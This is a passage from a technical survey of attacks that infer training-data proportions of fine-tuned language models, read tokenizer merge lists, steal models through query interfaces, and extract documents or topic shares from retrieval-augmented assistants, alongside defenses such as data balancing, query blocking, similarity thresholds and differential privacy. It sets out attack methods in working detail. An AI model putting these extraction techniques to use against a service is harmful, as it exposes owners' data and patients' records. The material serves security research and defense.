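Which attack works better depends on how the owner trained the model. In question-answering mode, the model learns only to predict the doctor's answer $y$ from the patient's message $x$. In chat-completion mode, it learns to predict the whole conversation. Since

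$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x),$$

chat-completion training adds the term $\log p(x)$, which covers the patient's message. That is where most of the clues to gender are. The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three true shares.

| Base model | Training mode | Error, counting | Error, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Question answering | 17.8 | 8.5 |
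| Pythia | Question answering | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | Question answering | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 1 | Chat completion | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | Chat completion | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | Chat completion | 1.1 | 3.9 |

An attacker who always answered "50 percent" would have an average error of 13.3 points. Counting did no better than this in question-answering mode, and the shadow models did only slightly better against Pythia. Asking the two Llama models directly for the percentage also did no better, with average errors of about 13 to 16 points.

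Counting fails in question-answering mode because the base model's tendencies persist after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 64 percent of the patients Llama 1 wrote about were women. The estimate was about 67 percent after fine-tuning on data with 30 percent women, and within 1.5 points of 70 percent after fine-tuning on data with 70 percent women. Raising the true share by 40 points therefore moved the estimate by at most 5 points.

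The shadow-model results may overstate the attack's accuracy. The true shares of 30, 50 and 70 percent were all among the shares used to train the shadow models, and several of the reported errors are consistent with an attack that always returned a multiple of 10. For example, the error for Llama 3 in chat-completion mode at 50 percent averages 3.33 with a standard deviation of 4.7, which fits two exact estimates and one that is off by 10. The attack might be less accurate for a true share such as 44 percent.

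In question-answering mode, the attack also depends on knowing the base model. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 1 using shadow models trained from Llama 3, the error at true shares of 30 and 70 percent rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, the same as always guessing 50 percent. In chat-completion mode, using the wrong base model made little difference.

Where counting works, it needs few samples. With Llama 3 in chat-completion mode, 500 generated texts brought the error below 2 points, about the same as a random sample of 500 real records. An outsider sampling through a retriever would need to know the inclusion probabilities to match that accuracy. The shadow-model attack needs about 300,000 texts from the target alone, a volume many services would notice.

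Estimates for less common properties were biased, and generating more texts would not remove the bias. In another test, Huang and colleagues used 50,000 conversations, of which 5.1 percent concerned mental disorders, 12.7 percent digestive disorders and 10.6 percent childbirth. Estimates from counting the texts that Llama 3 generated in chat-completion mode were off by 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively. The base model wrote about childbirth in only 0.3 percent of texts, and Huang and colleagues suspect that its safety training had suppressed the subject.

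A simple way to describe this is as a weighted average of the true share $r$ and the base model's share $r_0$:

$$\hat r \approx w\,r + (1-w)\,r_0.$$

If all three estimates were too low, $w$ was about 0.8 for mental disorders, 0.6 for digestive disorders and 0.55 for childbirth. An outsider can measure $r_0$ if the base model is public, but can't solve for $r$ because they don't know $w$, which differs between topics. Repeated attempts can show how readily a retriever returns a note, but there is no comparable test for a model's bias.

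### Shifting the proportions after training

An owner can train the model to give a misleading answer. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) does this with two alignment methods that developers normally use to make models more helpful or less harmful. Here the methods only change how often a property appears in the model's texts, so the experiments don't show that ordinary alignment training protects against these attacks.

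The owner first picks a target share $r_t$ that gives nothing away, such as 50 percent women. One method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 500 texts, measures the current share $\hat r$ of women in them, and rewards each text $o$ as follows:

$$R(o) = \begin{cases} P(o) & \text{if } \hat r < r_t - \epsilon \\ 1 - P(o) & \text{if } \hat r > r_t + \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

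where $P(o)$ is 1 if the patient is a woman and 0 if not. With too few women, texts about women earn the reward, and with too many, texts about men do. The process repeats until the share is within $\epsilon$ (3 points) of the target. The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), prepares pairs of texts in advance and trains the model to prefer the one that would move the share toward the target.

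On Llama 1 in chat-completion mode, the defenses had these effects on the two attacks, again in percentage points:

| Defense | Error, counting | Error, shadow models | Quality of answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Removing records to balance the training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both alignment methods stop the counting attack without making the answers worse, but shadow models still estimate the proportions much better than always guessing 50 percent. Balancing the data protects against both attacks, but the owner has to retrain the model and give up some data. In a test with medical calculations, balancing lowered accuracy from 37 to 35 percent, while the alignment methods left it at 37.

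DPO may leave the training data proportions exposed, even though the attacker's error of 17.4 makes it look like the strongest protection. If every defended model wrote about exactly 50 percent women, the error would be 13.3. The larger error suggests that DPO pushed the models past that target, so that those trained on fewer women now write about more of them. Word frequencies also suggest this reversal. On new prompts, "his" normally became rarer as the share of women in the training data rose, with a correlation of −0.93, but after DPO the correlation was +0.54. An attacker who knew about the defense could reverse the relationship to estimate the proportions.

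New wording also weakens the protection. Huang and colleagues tried four openings not used in the alignment training. Estimates from counting were off by 4.2 points without a defense, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. With GRPO, the error fell to 4.6 points when the opening asked the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns during a consultation. The word "her" still tracked the share of women almost perfectly under both methods, so an attacker who built shadow models around such words might do better than these tests suggest.

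The owner also has to decide in advance which properties to hide. Huang and colleagues shifted two diagnoses at once, but a clinic could hardly list every proportion that might interest a rival. Differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any single record, gives little protection against estimates of proportions.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Sometimes a company publishes a tokenizer that reveals the training data proportions without any queries. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads, and it has its own training data. The usual training method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes (roughly, characters), merges the most frequent pair of neighbors in the data into one token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. This produces an ordered list of merges, which many companies publish so that customers can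 work out what a query will cost.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges to calculate the make-up of the data. Suppose the data is a mix of English and program code, and $\alpha$ is the share of code. At some step, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per 1,000 bytes of English and 6 times per 1,000 bytes of code. A semicolon followed by a line break never occurs in the English but occurs 20 times in the code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair at this step, that pair must have been the more frequent one overall:

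$$20\alpha \ge 30(1-\alpha) + 6\alpha, \qquad \text{so} \quad \alpha \ge 0.68.$$

At another step, a pair with 24 occurrences in English and 10 in code might be chosen over one with 2 and 16. Then $24 - 14\alpha \ge 2 + 14\alpha$, so $\alpha$, the share of code, is at most 0.79. Together, the two merges narrow that share to between 68 and 79 percent, and a real list has many thousands of merges.

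In general, let $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ be the count of pair $p$ in category $i$ after the first $t-1$ merges, and let $m^{(t)}$ be the pair that the tokenizer merged next. The shares $\alpha_i$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m^{(t)}} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \qquad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

The attacker doesn't have the training data and takes the counts from similar text, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities least in total.

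The method was tested on tokenizers trained for the purpose on known mixtures of data. With five natural languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five sources of mostly English text, such as books, Wikipedia and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points, because the sources share most of their vocabulary. Random guesses were off by about 20 points.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the sample text matches the tokenizer's training data. In a test with ten languages, taking the counts from Wikipedia when the tokenizer had been trained on general web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, which is considerable when the average language's share is 10 percent.

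Hayase and colleagues applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that their training data was 63 percent code for GPT-3.5, 58 percent code for the early Claude models, and 39 percent non-English text for GPT-4o. The models' own training data may have different proportions. For the first Llama model, they estimated that books made up 23 percent of the tokenizer's data, while the published figure for the model's data is 4.5 percent. They suspect that the tokenizer was trained on a different collection.

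A knowledge base could leak information about its distribution in a similar way if its owner published anything sorted by frequency. For example, if the clinic's website suggested search terms in order of how many notes contain them, each pair of neighboring terms would give an outsider one inequality between their note counts.

### Copying a small model exactly

In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy the model itself rather than learn about its data. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to build a copy that behaves the same way. How closely the inputs must resemble the training data depends on the type of model.

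For simple models, they don't have to resemble it at all. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, start with logistic regression, which turns $d$ input values into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

If the service returns the probability, each query gives one linear equation for the unknown weights $w$ and constant $\beta$. There are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random inputs are enough to solve for them. Solving for the tested models' parameters took 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

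If the clinic had a model that predicted from 40 measurements whether a patient would return to hospital, 41 queries would copy it exactly, whether it had learned from 1,000 patients or a million. Those queries would not recover any patient's record. With a retriever, the number of queries needed to copy the notes grows with the size of the collection.

Random inputs also worked for copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, though the copy needed five queries per unknown to agree with the original on more than 99.9 percent of inputs.

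When the service returns only a label, such as "yes" or "no", the choice of inputs starts to matter because most labels add little information. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing inputs for models with two possible labels. Random inputs did worst, and searching along lines for the points where the label changes did better. The most efficient method was to train a rough copy, query the points where the copy's predictions were least certain, and train it again. The copy matched the original model on over 99 percent of test inputs after an average of 827 queries, about 20 times as many as were needed when the service returned probabilities.

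An attack on Amazon's prediction service also revealed proportions. By default, the service divided each numerical input into bins that held equal numbers of training records. Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by changing one input until the output jumped. If a model with four bins had edges at ages 31, 47 and 66, a quarter of the patients in its training data would be under 31. The attacker learns this exact proportion without sampling any records.

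### Which inputs copy a large network

Solving equations doesn't work for copying deep neural networks. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried it on image classifiers, and the copies did no better than chance. They instead trained the copy on the classifier's outputs for many ordinary photographs. Their attacker doesn't know what data the classifier was trained on or what its labels mean. Random photographs from an unrelated collection still produced a good copy, and copying a commercial image service cost as little as $30.

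Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the source of the query images affects the copied model. Their attack, later known as ActiveThief, sends the original model either random noise or photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and receives only the top label for each image. The table shows how often the copy and the original agreed on test images.

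| What the original classifies | 100,000 noise images | 30,000 random photos | 30,000 selected photos | 100,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 20% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Clothing | 18% | 72% | 83% | 84% |
| Animals and vehicles | 11% | 77% | 78% | 82% |
| Traffic signs | 46% | 84% | 87% | 91% |

The copy learned to read handwritten digits almost perfectly from the original's answers to ImageNet photographs, even though none of the photographs looks much like a digit from the test set. Querying with noise failed because the original gave nearly all of it the same few labels. The digit classifier mostly answered "6", and the classifier for animals and vehicles mostly answered "frog", so the copy saw hardly any examples of the other labels. An outsider has a similar problem with a retriever when a few hubs come back for almost any question.

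Pal and colleagues selected the photographs that the current copy placed closest to the boundary between two labels, then used the k-center rule to spread them out. ALDEN uses the same rule to choose its anchors, and Lyu and colleagues mention ActiveThief among earlier attacks based on active learning. Selection added between 1 and 12 percentage points, while replacing noise with random photographs had added between 38 and 77, even with fewer than a third as many queries.

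More detailed answers also help. With 10,000 queries, receiving all the probabilities instead of only the top label raised agreement from 64 to 77 percent for animals and vehicles, and from 73 to 87 percent for traffic signs.

Other attacks use a generative model to create suitable images. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. An attacker without suitable images can therefore compensate by making many more queries.

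It isn't clear how much of a copy's ability comes from the queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the Knockoff Nets attacker starts from a public network that can already recognize images. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes follow-up tests in which the attack worked well, provided both the original and the copy started from such a network. The two may therefore have had a lot in common before the attacker sent any queries.

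*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) takes this criticism further and argues that most of the reported success comes from the data the attacker already has. A fair test would compare the copy with a model that the attacker could have trained on the same data without querying the original. Recent work still gives attackers too much data. *D-ADD* (2025) says that attackers typically have little or no access to the original training data, yet the attacker in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) queries with 20 percent of the dataset that supplied the training data. Someone with a random fifth of the clinic's notes could estimate the share of heart patients by counting them, without using an API.

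### Language models and distillation

Random text is much more useful for copying language models than random noise is for copying image models. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2020) copied models that answer questions about a paragraph. The queries were paragraphs of random words, each with a question made by putting a word such as "what" before words picked from the paragraph. The copy scored 79 out of 100 on real questions, compared with 86 for a copy trained on real Wikipedia paragraphs and 91 for the original. Random words are still real words, whereas random pixels rarely resemble a photo. The copies also started from a pre-trained language model, so the criticism in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* applies to them too.

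One part of a large language model can be calculated exactly, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regression. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal vector $h$ of length $H$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W h.$$

$V$ is usually tens of thousands and $H$ only a few thousand. However many prompts the attacker sends, the score vectors $z$ can point in at most $H$ independent directions. The attacker can count these directions to find $H$ and use them to recover $W$, up to an unknown $H \times H$ matrix. Almost any varied set of prompts works, because the limit holds for every prompt.

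In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI's interface showed only the probabilities of the top few tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token, which was enough to reconstruct the other probabilities. They also found that the models' internal vectors had lengths of 1,024 and 2,048. The earlier layers stayed hidden, and the final layer contains little information about the proportions of the training data.

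Companies can copy a competing model's abilities without its parameters by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the three companies had concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning.

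These are accusations against competitors, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the other models improved. But the choice of subjects makes sense. Someone who wants a model that writes good code has to ask for code, and can choose requests that match the tasks the new model will face without knowing what share of Claude's training data was code.

Distillation also benefits from generalization, which copying a knowledge base does not. Training on an answer about one program can improve a model's answers about many others, but one patient's metformin dose doesn't help it infer the next patient's. An outsider who distilled the clinic's assistant could get a model that answers in the same style and reproduces facts from the notes the assistant retrieved. The model would have no specific information about patients whose notes were never retrieved, however many exchanges it was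 trained on.

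## Keeping a collection's statistics from being inferred

Most privacy methods hide individual records but release aggregates. *Privacy Preservation of Aggregates in Hidden Databases* addresses the reverse case, where individual records must be searchable but aggregates should stay hidden. An airline, for example, has to show its flights to anyone who searches, but may want to hide which flights tend to be nearly empty because hijackers may prefer them. Encrypting or blurring the records, as ordinary privacy methods do, would ruin the search. Dasgupta and colleagues instead leave the real records unchanged and increase the number of queries needed to draw a random sample of them.

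### Dummy records against sampling

Their method, COUNTER-SAMPLER, is for search forms on which users pick values for some attributes, such as the make and color of a car. The form returns at most $k$ records. If more than $k$ match, the user sees the highest-ranked ones and a notice that there are others. The samplers that the method defends against can't use such results, because the ranking has chosen them. They rely on searches with between 1 and $k$ matches, and the owner makes those rare by adding dummy records with invented but plausible values:

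1. For every combination of values for $d-1$ attributes that matches no record, add $k+1$ dummies that match it. Searches with fewer than $d$ conditions then never come back empty.
2. For every combination of values for $b-1$ attributes that matches between 1 and $k$ records, add dummies until $k+1$ records match. Searches with fewer than $b$ conditions then have either no matches or too many.
3. Mark each record as real or dummy with a CAPTCHA, an image that people can read but software struggles with.

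For example, if $k$ is 10 and the site has seven red diesel vans, the owner adds four imaginary ones. The owner takes the first step because an empty result also helps a sampler, by ruling out many other searches at once.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and US census records. Dummies made up 24.7 percent of each final database.

| Database | Sampler | Records sampled | Queries without dummies | Queries with dummies |
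|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 synthetic records | HIDDEN-DB-SAMPLER | 100 | 1,987 | 23,751 |
| 100,000 synthetic records | HYBRID-SAMPLER | 100 | 851 | 12,878 |
| 32,561 census records | HIDDEN-DB-SAMPLER | 30 | 277 | 1,423 |

Ordinary users have to skip the dummies. In a trial on the census data, 1.1 percent of searches returned only dummies. This rose to about 4 percent when dummies made up just over half of the database. Larger databases needed proportionally fewer dummies, which made up 49 percent of the total with 10,000 real records but 6 percent with 100,000. That drop is probably exaggerated, because the researchers made the larger databases by drawing census records with replacement, so many records appeared several times.

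The method also comes with a formal guarantee, defined as a game. The outsider wins by naming a range that contains the true count. The owner sets the width of the range and the confidence the outsider must exceed, and the guarantee limits the outsider's chance of winning to 50 percent for a given number of queries.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the protection measured in the experiments. Collecting $s$ random samples is proven to take at least $4s(b-d)/3$ queries on average, provided that the database has at most $2^{d-1}$ records. For 100,000 records, $d$ would have to be at least 18, but the tests in the table used 6. The synthetic records have 30 attributes, so $b$ can be at most 30, and the guaranteed minimum is then at most 16 queries per sample, fewer than the 20 or so that HIDDEN-DB-SAMPLER needed without any defense. Setting $d$ to 18 would also take at least 162,000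 dummies, more than the number of real records. Dasgupta and colleagues call the bound loose, and the measured delays are better evidence that the method works.

The clinic could not use the method unchanged. Its assistant retrieves three notes for every question, so no question has too many or too few matches. Adding 250 invented diabetes notes would change the shares of heart disease, diabetes and mental health notes from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 40, 44 and 16 percent. But the language model would then use the invented notes to answer nurses' questions.

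### Hiding totals by randomized generalization

Dummies don't stop an outsider who only wants a total, because estimating a total doesn't require a random sample of cars. The ZIP code estimator counts the cars in one random ZIP code and multiplies by the number of ZIP codes. Jin and colleagues developed *randomized generalization* to stop such estimates without dummies or CAPTCHAs.

The estimator depends on each car appearing under exactly one ZIP code, so the owner lets cars appear under more than one. A search for ZIP code 20052 returns all the cars there and a few randomly chosen ones from elsewhere in the city, and the site lists them all as being in "Washington, DC". Returning every car in the city for every search would be useless as a defense, because anyone who knew about the practice could correct for it. In a city with three ZIP codes and four cars, the estimate would be $4 \times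 3 = 12$, and dividing by three would give the correct number.

In the simpler version of the method, the owner chooses a factor $\gamma$, such as 4, and draws a secret number $\mu$ between 1 and $\gamma$. Each car appears under $\gamma$ ZIP codes with probability $(\mu-1)/(\gamma-1)$, and otherwise only under its own. The average number of ZIP codes per car is then

$$\frac{\mu-1}{\gamma-1}\cdot\gamma + \frac{\gamma-\mu}{\gamma-1}\cdot 1 = \mu,$$

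so the estimated total is $\mu$ times too high. With $\gamma = 4$, an estimate of 40,000 could mean anything from 10,000 to 40,000 cars, and more searches would not narrow the range.

This protection weakens if each record has a unique number, because repeats then reveal something about $\mu$. Jin and colleagues tested the protection on a database of 47,816 US research grants and on smaller copies with 25, 50 and 75 percent of the records. The estimated totals were almost equal for all four, as intended, but after about 20 searches the number of repeats began to distinguish the databases.

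The second version, RG-SUPPRESS, also disguises the repeats. With $\gamma = 2$, it can make five cars look like ten. Each of the five appears under three ZIP codes, while nine of the ten appear under one ZIP code each and the tenth appears under six. Both groups produce 15 appearances and 15 ways of finding the same car under two different ZIP codes (three for each of the five cars, or 15 for the tenth car alone). The groups differ in how often the same car turns up under three ZIP codes, which takes longer to notice. With this version, it took about 100 searches to tell the four grant databases apart.

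About 90 percent of the records in each answer were also in the original answer. Thirteen students rated their satisfaction with 20 searches and preferred RG-SUPPRESS to COUNTER-SAMPLER even when only 10 percent of the records were dummies.

Randomized generalization hides totals but does little to hide shares. If a site has 30,000 cars, including 3,000 hybrids, and $\mu$ is 2, the estimates will be about 60,000 and 6,000, so the share of hybrids is still 10 percent. RG-SUPPRESS also assigns the extra ZIP codes without regard to the type of car, so on average it preserves the shares within each city. A clinic that used such a method could hide how many patients it has, but not what proportion have diabetes. Because shares are easy to estimate from a random sample, COUNTER-SAMPLER is more useful than randomized generalization for hiding them.

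### Why differential privacy does not hide topic shares

Differential privacy is the best-known formal guarantee for sensitive data. Arzanipour and colleagues apply it to RAG by comparing two knowledge bases, $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$, that differ in a single document. A randomized system $M$ satisfies the guarantee if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(\mathcal D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\mathcal D') \in S] + \delta,$$

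where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and leaving $\delta$ aside, one patient's note can make any answer at most 11 percent more likely. An outsider who sees the answer therefore learns very little about whether that note is in the collection.

Topic shares depend on many notes at once. Replacing $\mathcal D$ with a collection that differs in $m$ notes takes $m$ single steps, and each step may multiply the probability by $e^\varepsilon$. The guarantee for the whole change is only

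$$\Pr[M(\mathcal D) \in S] \le e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\mathcal D_m) \in S],$$

where $\mathcal D_m$ is the changed collection. For ten notes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 2.7. For a topic of 1,000 documents it is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, which is no protection at all. An answer could be almost certain if the collection includes the topic and practically impossible if it doesn't, without violating the guarantee.

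Differential privacy is a common way to publish aggregates. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an owner could add random noise to the number of documents on that topic and announce the result, which would be within 30 of the true 1,000 about 95 percent of the time. Each document would still have its full protection, but everyone would know the size of the topic to within 3 percent.

The retriever described by Arzanipour and colleagues could even make the outsider's work easier. It adds random noise of typical size $1/\varepsilon$ to every similarity score before picking the top $k$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the noise is around 10, while cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. The retriever would be at most 15 percent more likely to return a note with a similarity of 0.8 than one with 0.1. A nurse would get almost random notes, and an outsider would get an almost unbiased sample without correcting for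 inclusion probabilities.

The guarantee can also be weak for single documents. A retriever can return a patient's note only if the note is in the collection, so $\delta$ must be at least the probability of returning it. In a useful system, that probability should be high when the question is about that patient. Arzanipour and colleagues claim protection only against membership inference and don't suggest that their retriever hides topic shares.

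*Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) observes that most formal notions of privacy protect specific elements of a dataset and not its statistical properties. It defines the attacker's goal as learning about the distribution that the data comes from. A guarantee against this has to compare whole distributions. The owner lists pairs of distributions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that an outsider should be unable to tell apart, and for each pair the system has to satisfy

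$$\Pr[M(X) \in S \mid X \sim \theta_1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X) \in S \mid X \sim \theta_2] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ exchanged.

Suppose the clinic wants to hide whether 20 or 30 percent of its notes concern diabetes, and an outsider considers both equally likely at first. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, all the answers together could raise the outsider's confidence in either figure to at most 52.5 percent. But this protection would make even a simple count very inaccurate. The two cases differ by about 100 notes, so the noise has to be 100 times as large as the noise needed to hide one note. Its typical size would be 1,000, as many notes as the clinic has.

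*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) develops methods that satisfy such a guarantee and tests them on real datasets against a property inference attack. It describes this as the first evaluation of methods with theoretical guarantees for global properties. Nobody seems to have built a RAG system with this kind of guarantee. The guarantee would have to cover the answers to every possible series of questions, even though a useful assistant gives different answers when its notes differ. The owner would also have to decide in advance which proportions to hide, as with the alignment defenses for fine-tuned models.

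### Defenses tested on RAG systems

Researchers have tested on RAG systems several simpler defenses that offer no formal guarantees. Lyu and colleagues tried four against ALDEN and reported the results in charts without exact values.

| Defense | What the system did | Effect on ALDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewrote each question in five ways before retrieval | Leakage stayed high |
| Noise | Added random noise to every document's embedding | Fewer personal items, and substantially fewer chunks in the attack with general seed topics |
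| Re-ranking | Reordered the retrieved chunks to favor variety | Minimal |
| Summarizing | Had a language model summarize each chunk before the answer | No substantial reduction |

Some of these results follow from how Lyu and colleagues set up the tests. They retrieved three chunks for each paraphrase, so one question could bring back up to 15 chunks instead of three. Reordering three chunks doesn't change which three the model receives. Lyu and colleagues mention that a re-ranker could protect more if it removed chunks with private details, but the one they tested ranked chunks only by relevance and variety.

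Noise was the only one of the four that clearly helped, and the amounts were large, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.9. The default encoder produces embeddings of length 1 with 384 numbers each. If the noise was added to each number separately, its total length was about $0.1\sqrt{384} \approx 2$ at the lowest setting, twice the length of the embedding, and nearly 18 at the highest. Lyu and colleagues warn that high noise makes the system impractical, but even the lowest setting would probably make searches noticeably worse.

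They also found that the attack extracted less when the system retrieved fewer chunks per question. Going from three chunks to one would triple the number of questions an outsider needs for a sample of a given size. It would also give the model less text to answer from.

Qi and colleagues tested four defenses in their benchmark, using six attacks on four collections. One acts before retrieval, one during retrieval, and two when the model writes its answer:

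- Query blocking has a language model judge each question before retrieval and reject those that seem to be trying to extract text.
- A similarity threshold removes retrieved chunks that are not close enough to the question.
- A system instruction tells the model not to reveal raw or private text.
- A summarizing instruction tells the model to summarize the chunks and include only what the question requires.

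Query blocking rejected most questions that openly asked the model to repeat its context, but it did not stop IKEA, the keyword-based attack, whose questions look ordinary. The system instruction was also less effective against IKEA than against the other attacks.

The threshold gave the strongest protection overall. Qi and colleagues score retrieval by the number of distinct chunks as a percentage of all the chunks an attack retrieves. The threshold reduced this score from 60.9 to 24.0 for DGEA, which aims each query far from the text it has already extracted, and from 56.9 to 28.7 for an attack that aims at random points in the embedding space. The score fell only from 26.5 to 22.4 for CopyBreak, a later version of RAG-Thief, and rose from 24.5 to 31.3 for IKEA. The scoring method may explain the increase, since a filter that removes mostly repeats leaves a larger percentage of distinct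 chunks.

A stricter threshold protects the collection better but makes the system less useful. With a minimum similarity of 0.5 or 0.7, nearly all the attacks retrieved almost nothing. But between 0.3 and 0.7, the system also lost much of its ability to find relevant documents. Qi and colleagues describe this loss as great but don't give a figure, so an owner would have to measure it on real questions before choosing a threshold.

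A defense such as summarizing can do well in these tests and still leave the topic shares exposed. The next table gives results for two medical collections, one in Chinese and one in Vietnamese. The copying score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the answers match the wording of the retrieved chunks.

| Collection and attack | Retrieval score, no defense | Retrieval score, summarizing | Copying score, no defense | Copying score, summarizing |
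|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, random tokens | 15.0 | 15.0 | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| Chinese, DGEA | 51.0 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| Vietnamese, random tokens | 7.5 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Vietnamese, DGEA | 39.5 | 41.0 | 99.0 | 12.9 |

Summarizing greatly reduced the copying but had almost no effect on how many different chunks the attacks retrieved, and an outsider can usually still recognize a summary's topic. IKEA's copying score on the Chinese collection was 0.2 even without a defense, so by this measure the collection needed no protection, but 15.8 percent of the chunks IKEA retrieved were distinct.

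This may also explain why summarizing seemed to fail against ALDEN. Lyu and colleagues counted extracted chunks and personal details, and they note that sensitive details often survive in a summary. The benchmark instead uses a copying score, which falls as soon as the wording changes.

Rewriting the whole collection in advance reduces copying further. Qi and colleagues tested one such method, SAGE, on two smaller collections, and it did better than summarizing and the system instruction. They estimate that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost about \$217 and take more than ten days, and that rewriting 517,000 company emails would cost about \$6,100. At the medical rate, the clinic could rewrite its 1,000 notes for about \$2. But SAGE preserves each document's meaning, so the rewritten collection would have the same topic shares as the original.

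Neither set of tests measured how well an outsider could estimate the shares with a defense in place. An owner is well placed to measure this because it knows the true shares. The clinic could run the same estimation method on its own assistant with and without each defense, and compare the total variation distances between the estimated and true shares. If summarizing left the distance at 0.05, for example, it would be protecting the wording of the notes but not their distribution.

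### Limits on what users can ask and search

Many services limit the number of queries per account or internet address. In 2009, Dasgupta and colleagues cited a Google programming interface that allowed 1,000 per day. Such limits work best when each query reveals little. At the rates in their synthetic test, HIDDEN-DB-SAMPLER would get about 50 random records from 1,000 queries without dummies, but only about four with them. A sample of 50 can estimate a share of one half to within about 14 percentage points, while a sample of four is practically useless.

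A question limit alone protects a knowledge base from copying much better than it protects the topic shares. Copying the clinic's 1,000 notes takes at least 334 questions, but 34 are enough to retrieve a sample of about 100. Correcting for uneven retrieval takes more questions, but the error still shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the limit to a tenth would make the estimate only about three times less precise. With a limit of 20 questions a day, copying would take at least 17 days, but a sample of 100 notes would be delayed by only one day. The limit might also hinder a busy nurse.

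Some websites require a CAPTCHA before every search. Dasgupta and colleagues rejected this for their purpose because it also blocks legitimate software, such as services that compare prices across sites. Blocking automated access is less of a problem for a clinic whose assistant is only for staff.

Monitoring all of a user's questions together could reveal patterns that no single question does. Database researchers have long studied query auditing, in which the system uses everything a user has asked before to decide whether to answer. Dasgupta and colleagues ruled it out for public websites because they assume these can't track individual users, but an assistant with staff accounts can. The clinic could track how many different notes each account has retrieved and how widely they spread over topics, and compare this with other staff in the same role. An account that retrieved 600 of the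 1,000 notes in a week would stand out, but one that retrieved 100 might not, and 100 notes can be enough to estimate the topic shares. There seem to be no published tests of how well such monitoring detects this kind of estimation, or how often it would flag a nurse who simply has varied patients.

No one has directly tested access control against this kind of estimation either, but the case for it is stronger. If the cardiology staff can search only an index of heart notes, the retriever computes $R(q, \mathcal D_{\text{heart}})$ instead of $R(q, \mathcal D)$. Its results would be exactly the same whether the clinic had 20 mental health notes or 2,000. Restricting the index this way meets the guarantee for whole distributions with $\varepsilon = 0$ for everything outside the index, without added noise.

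The system has to apply permissions before it ranks the notes. If it takes the top three from the whole collection and then removes those the user may not see, the number left depends on the hidden notes. Separate indexes avoid this, but they prevent the system from answering some legitimate questions that require searching across indexes, such as how depression affects recovery from heart surgery. They also don't hide the shares within the part that a user can search.

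Everyone who uses a public assistant searches the same index, but the clinic can choose what goes into it. Balancing the training data protected fine-tuned models against estimates of the data's proportions, and an owner could try the same with a knowledge base. If the public index held 200 notes on each of the three topics, it would leave out 400 of the clinic's 1,000 notes, and an outsider who estimated the topic shares perfectly would find that each was one third. But some answers would get worse, and other proportions, such as the share of patients taking a certain drug, could still be informative.
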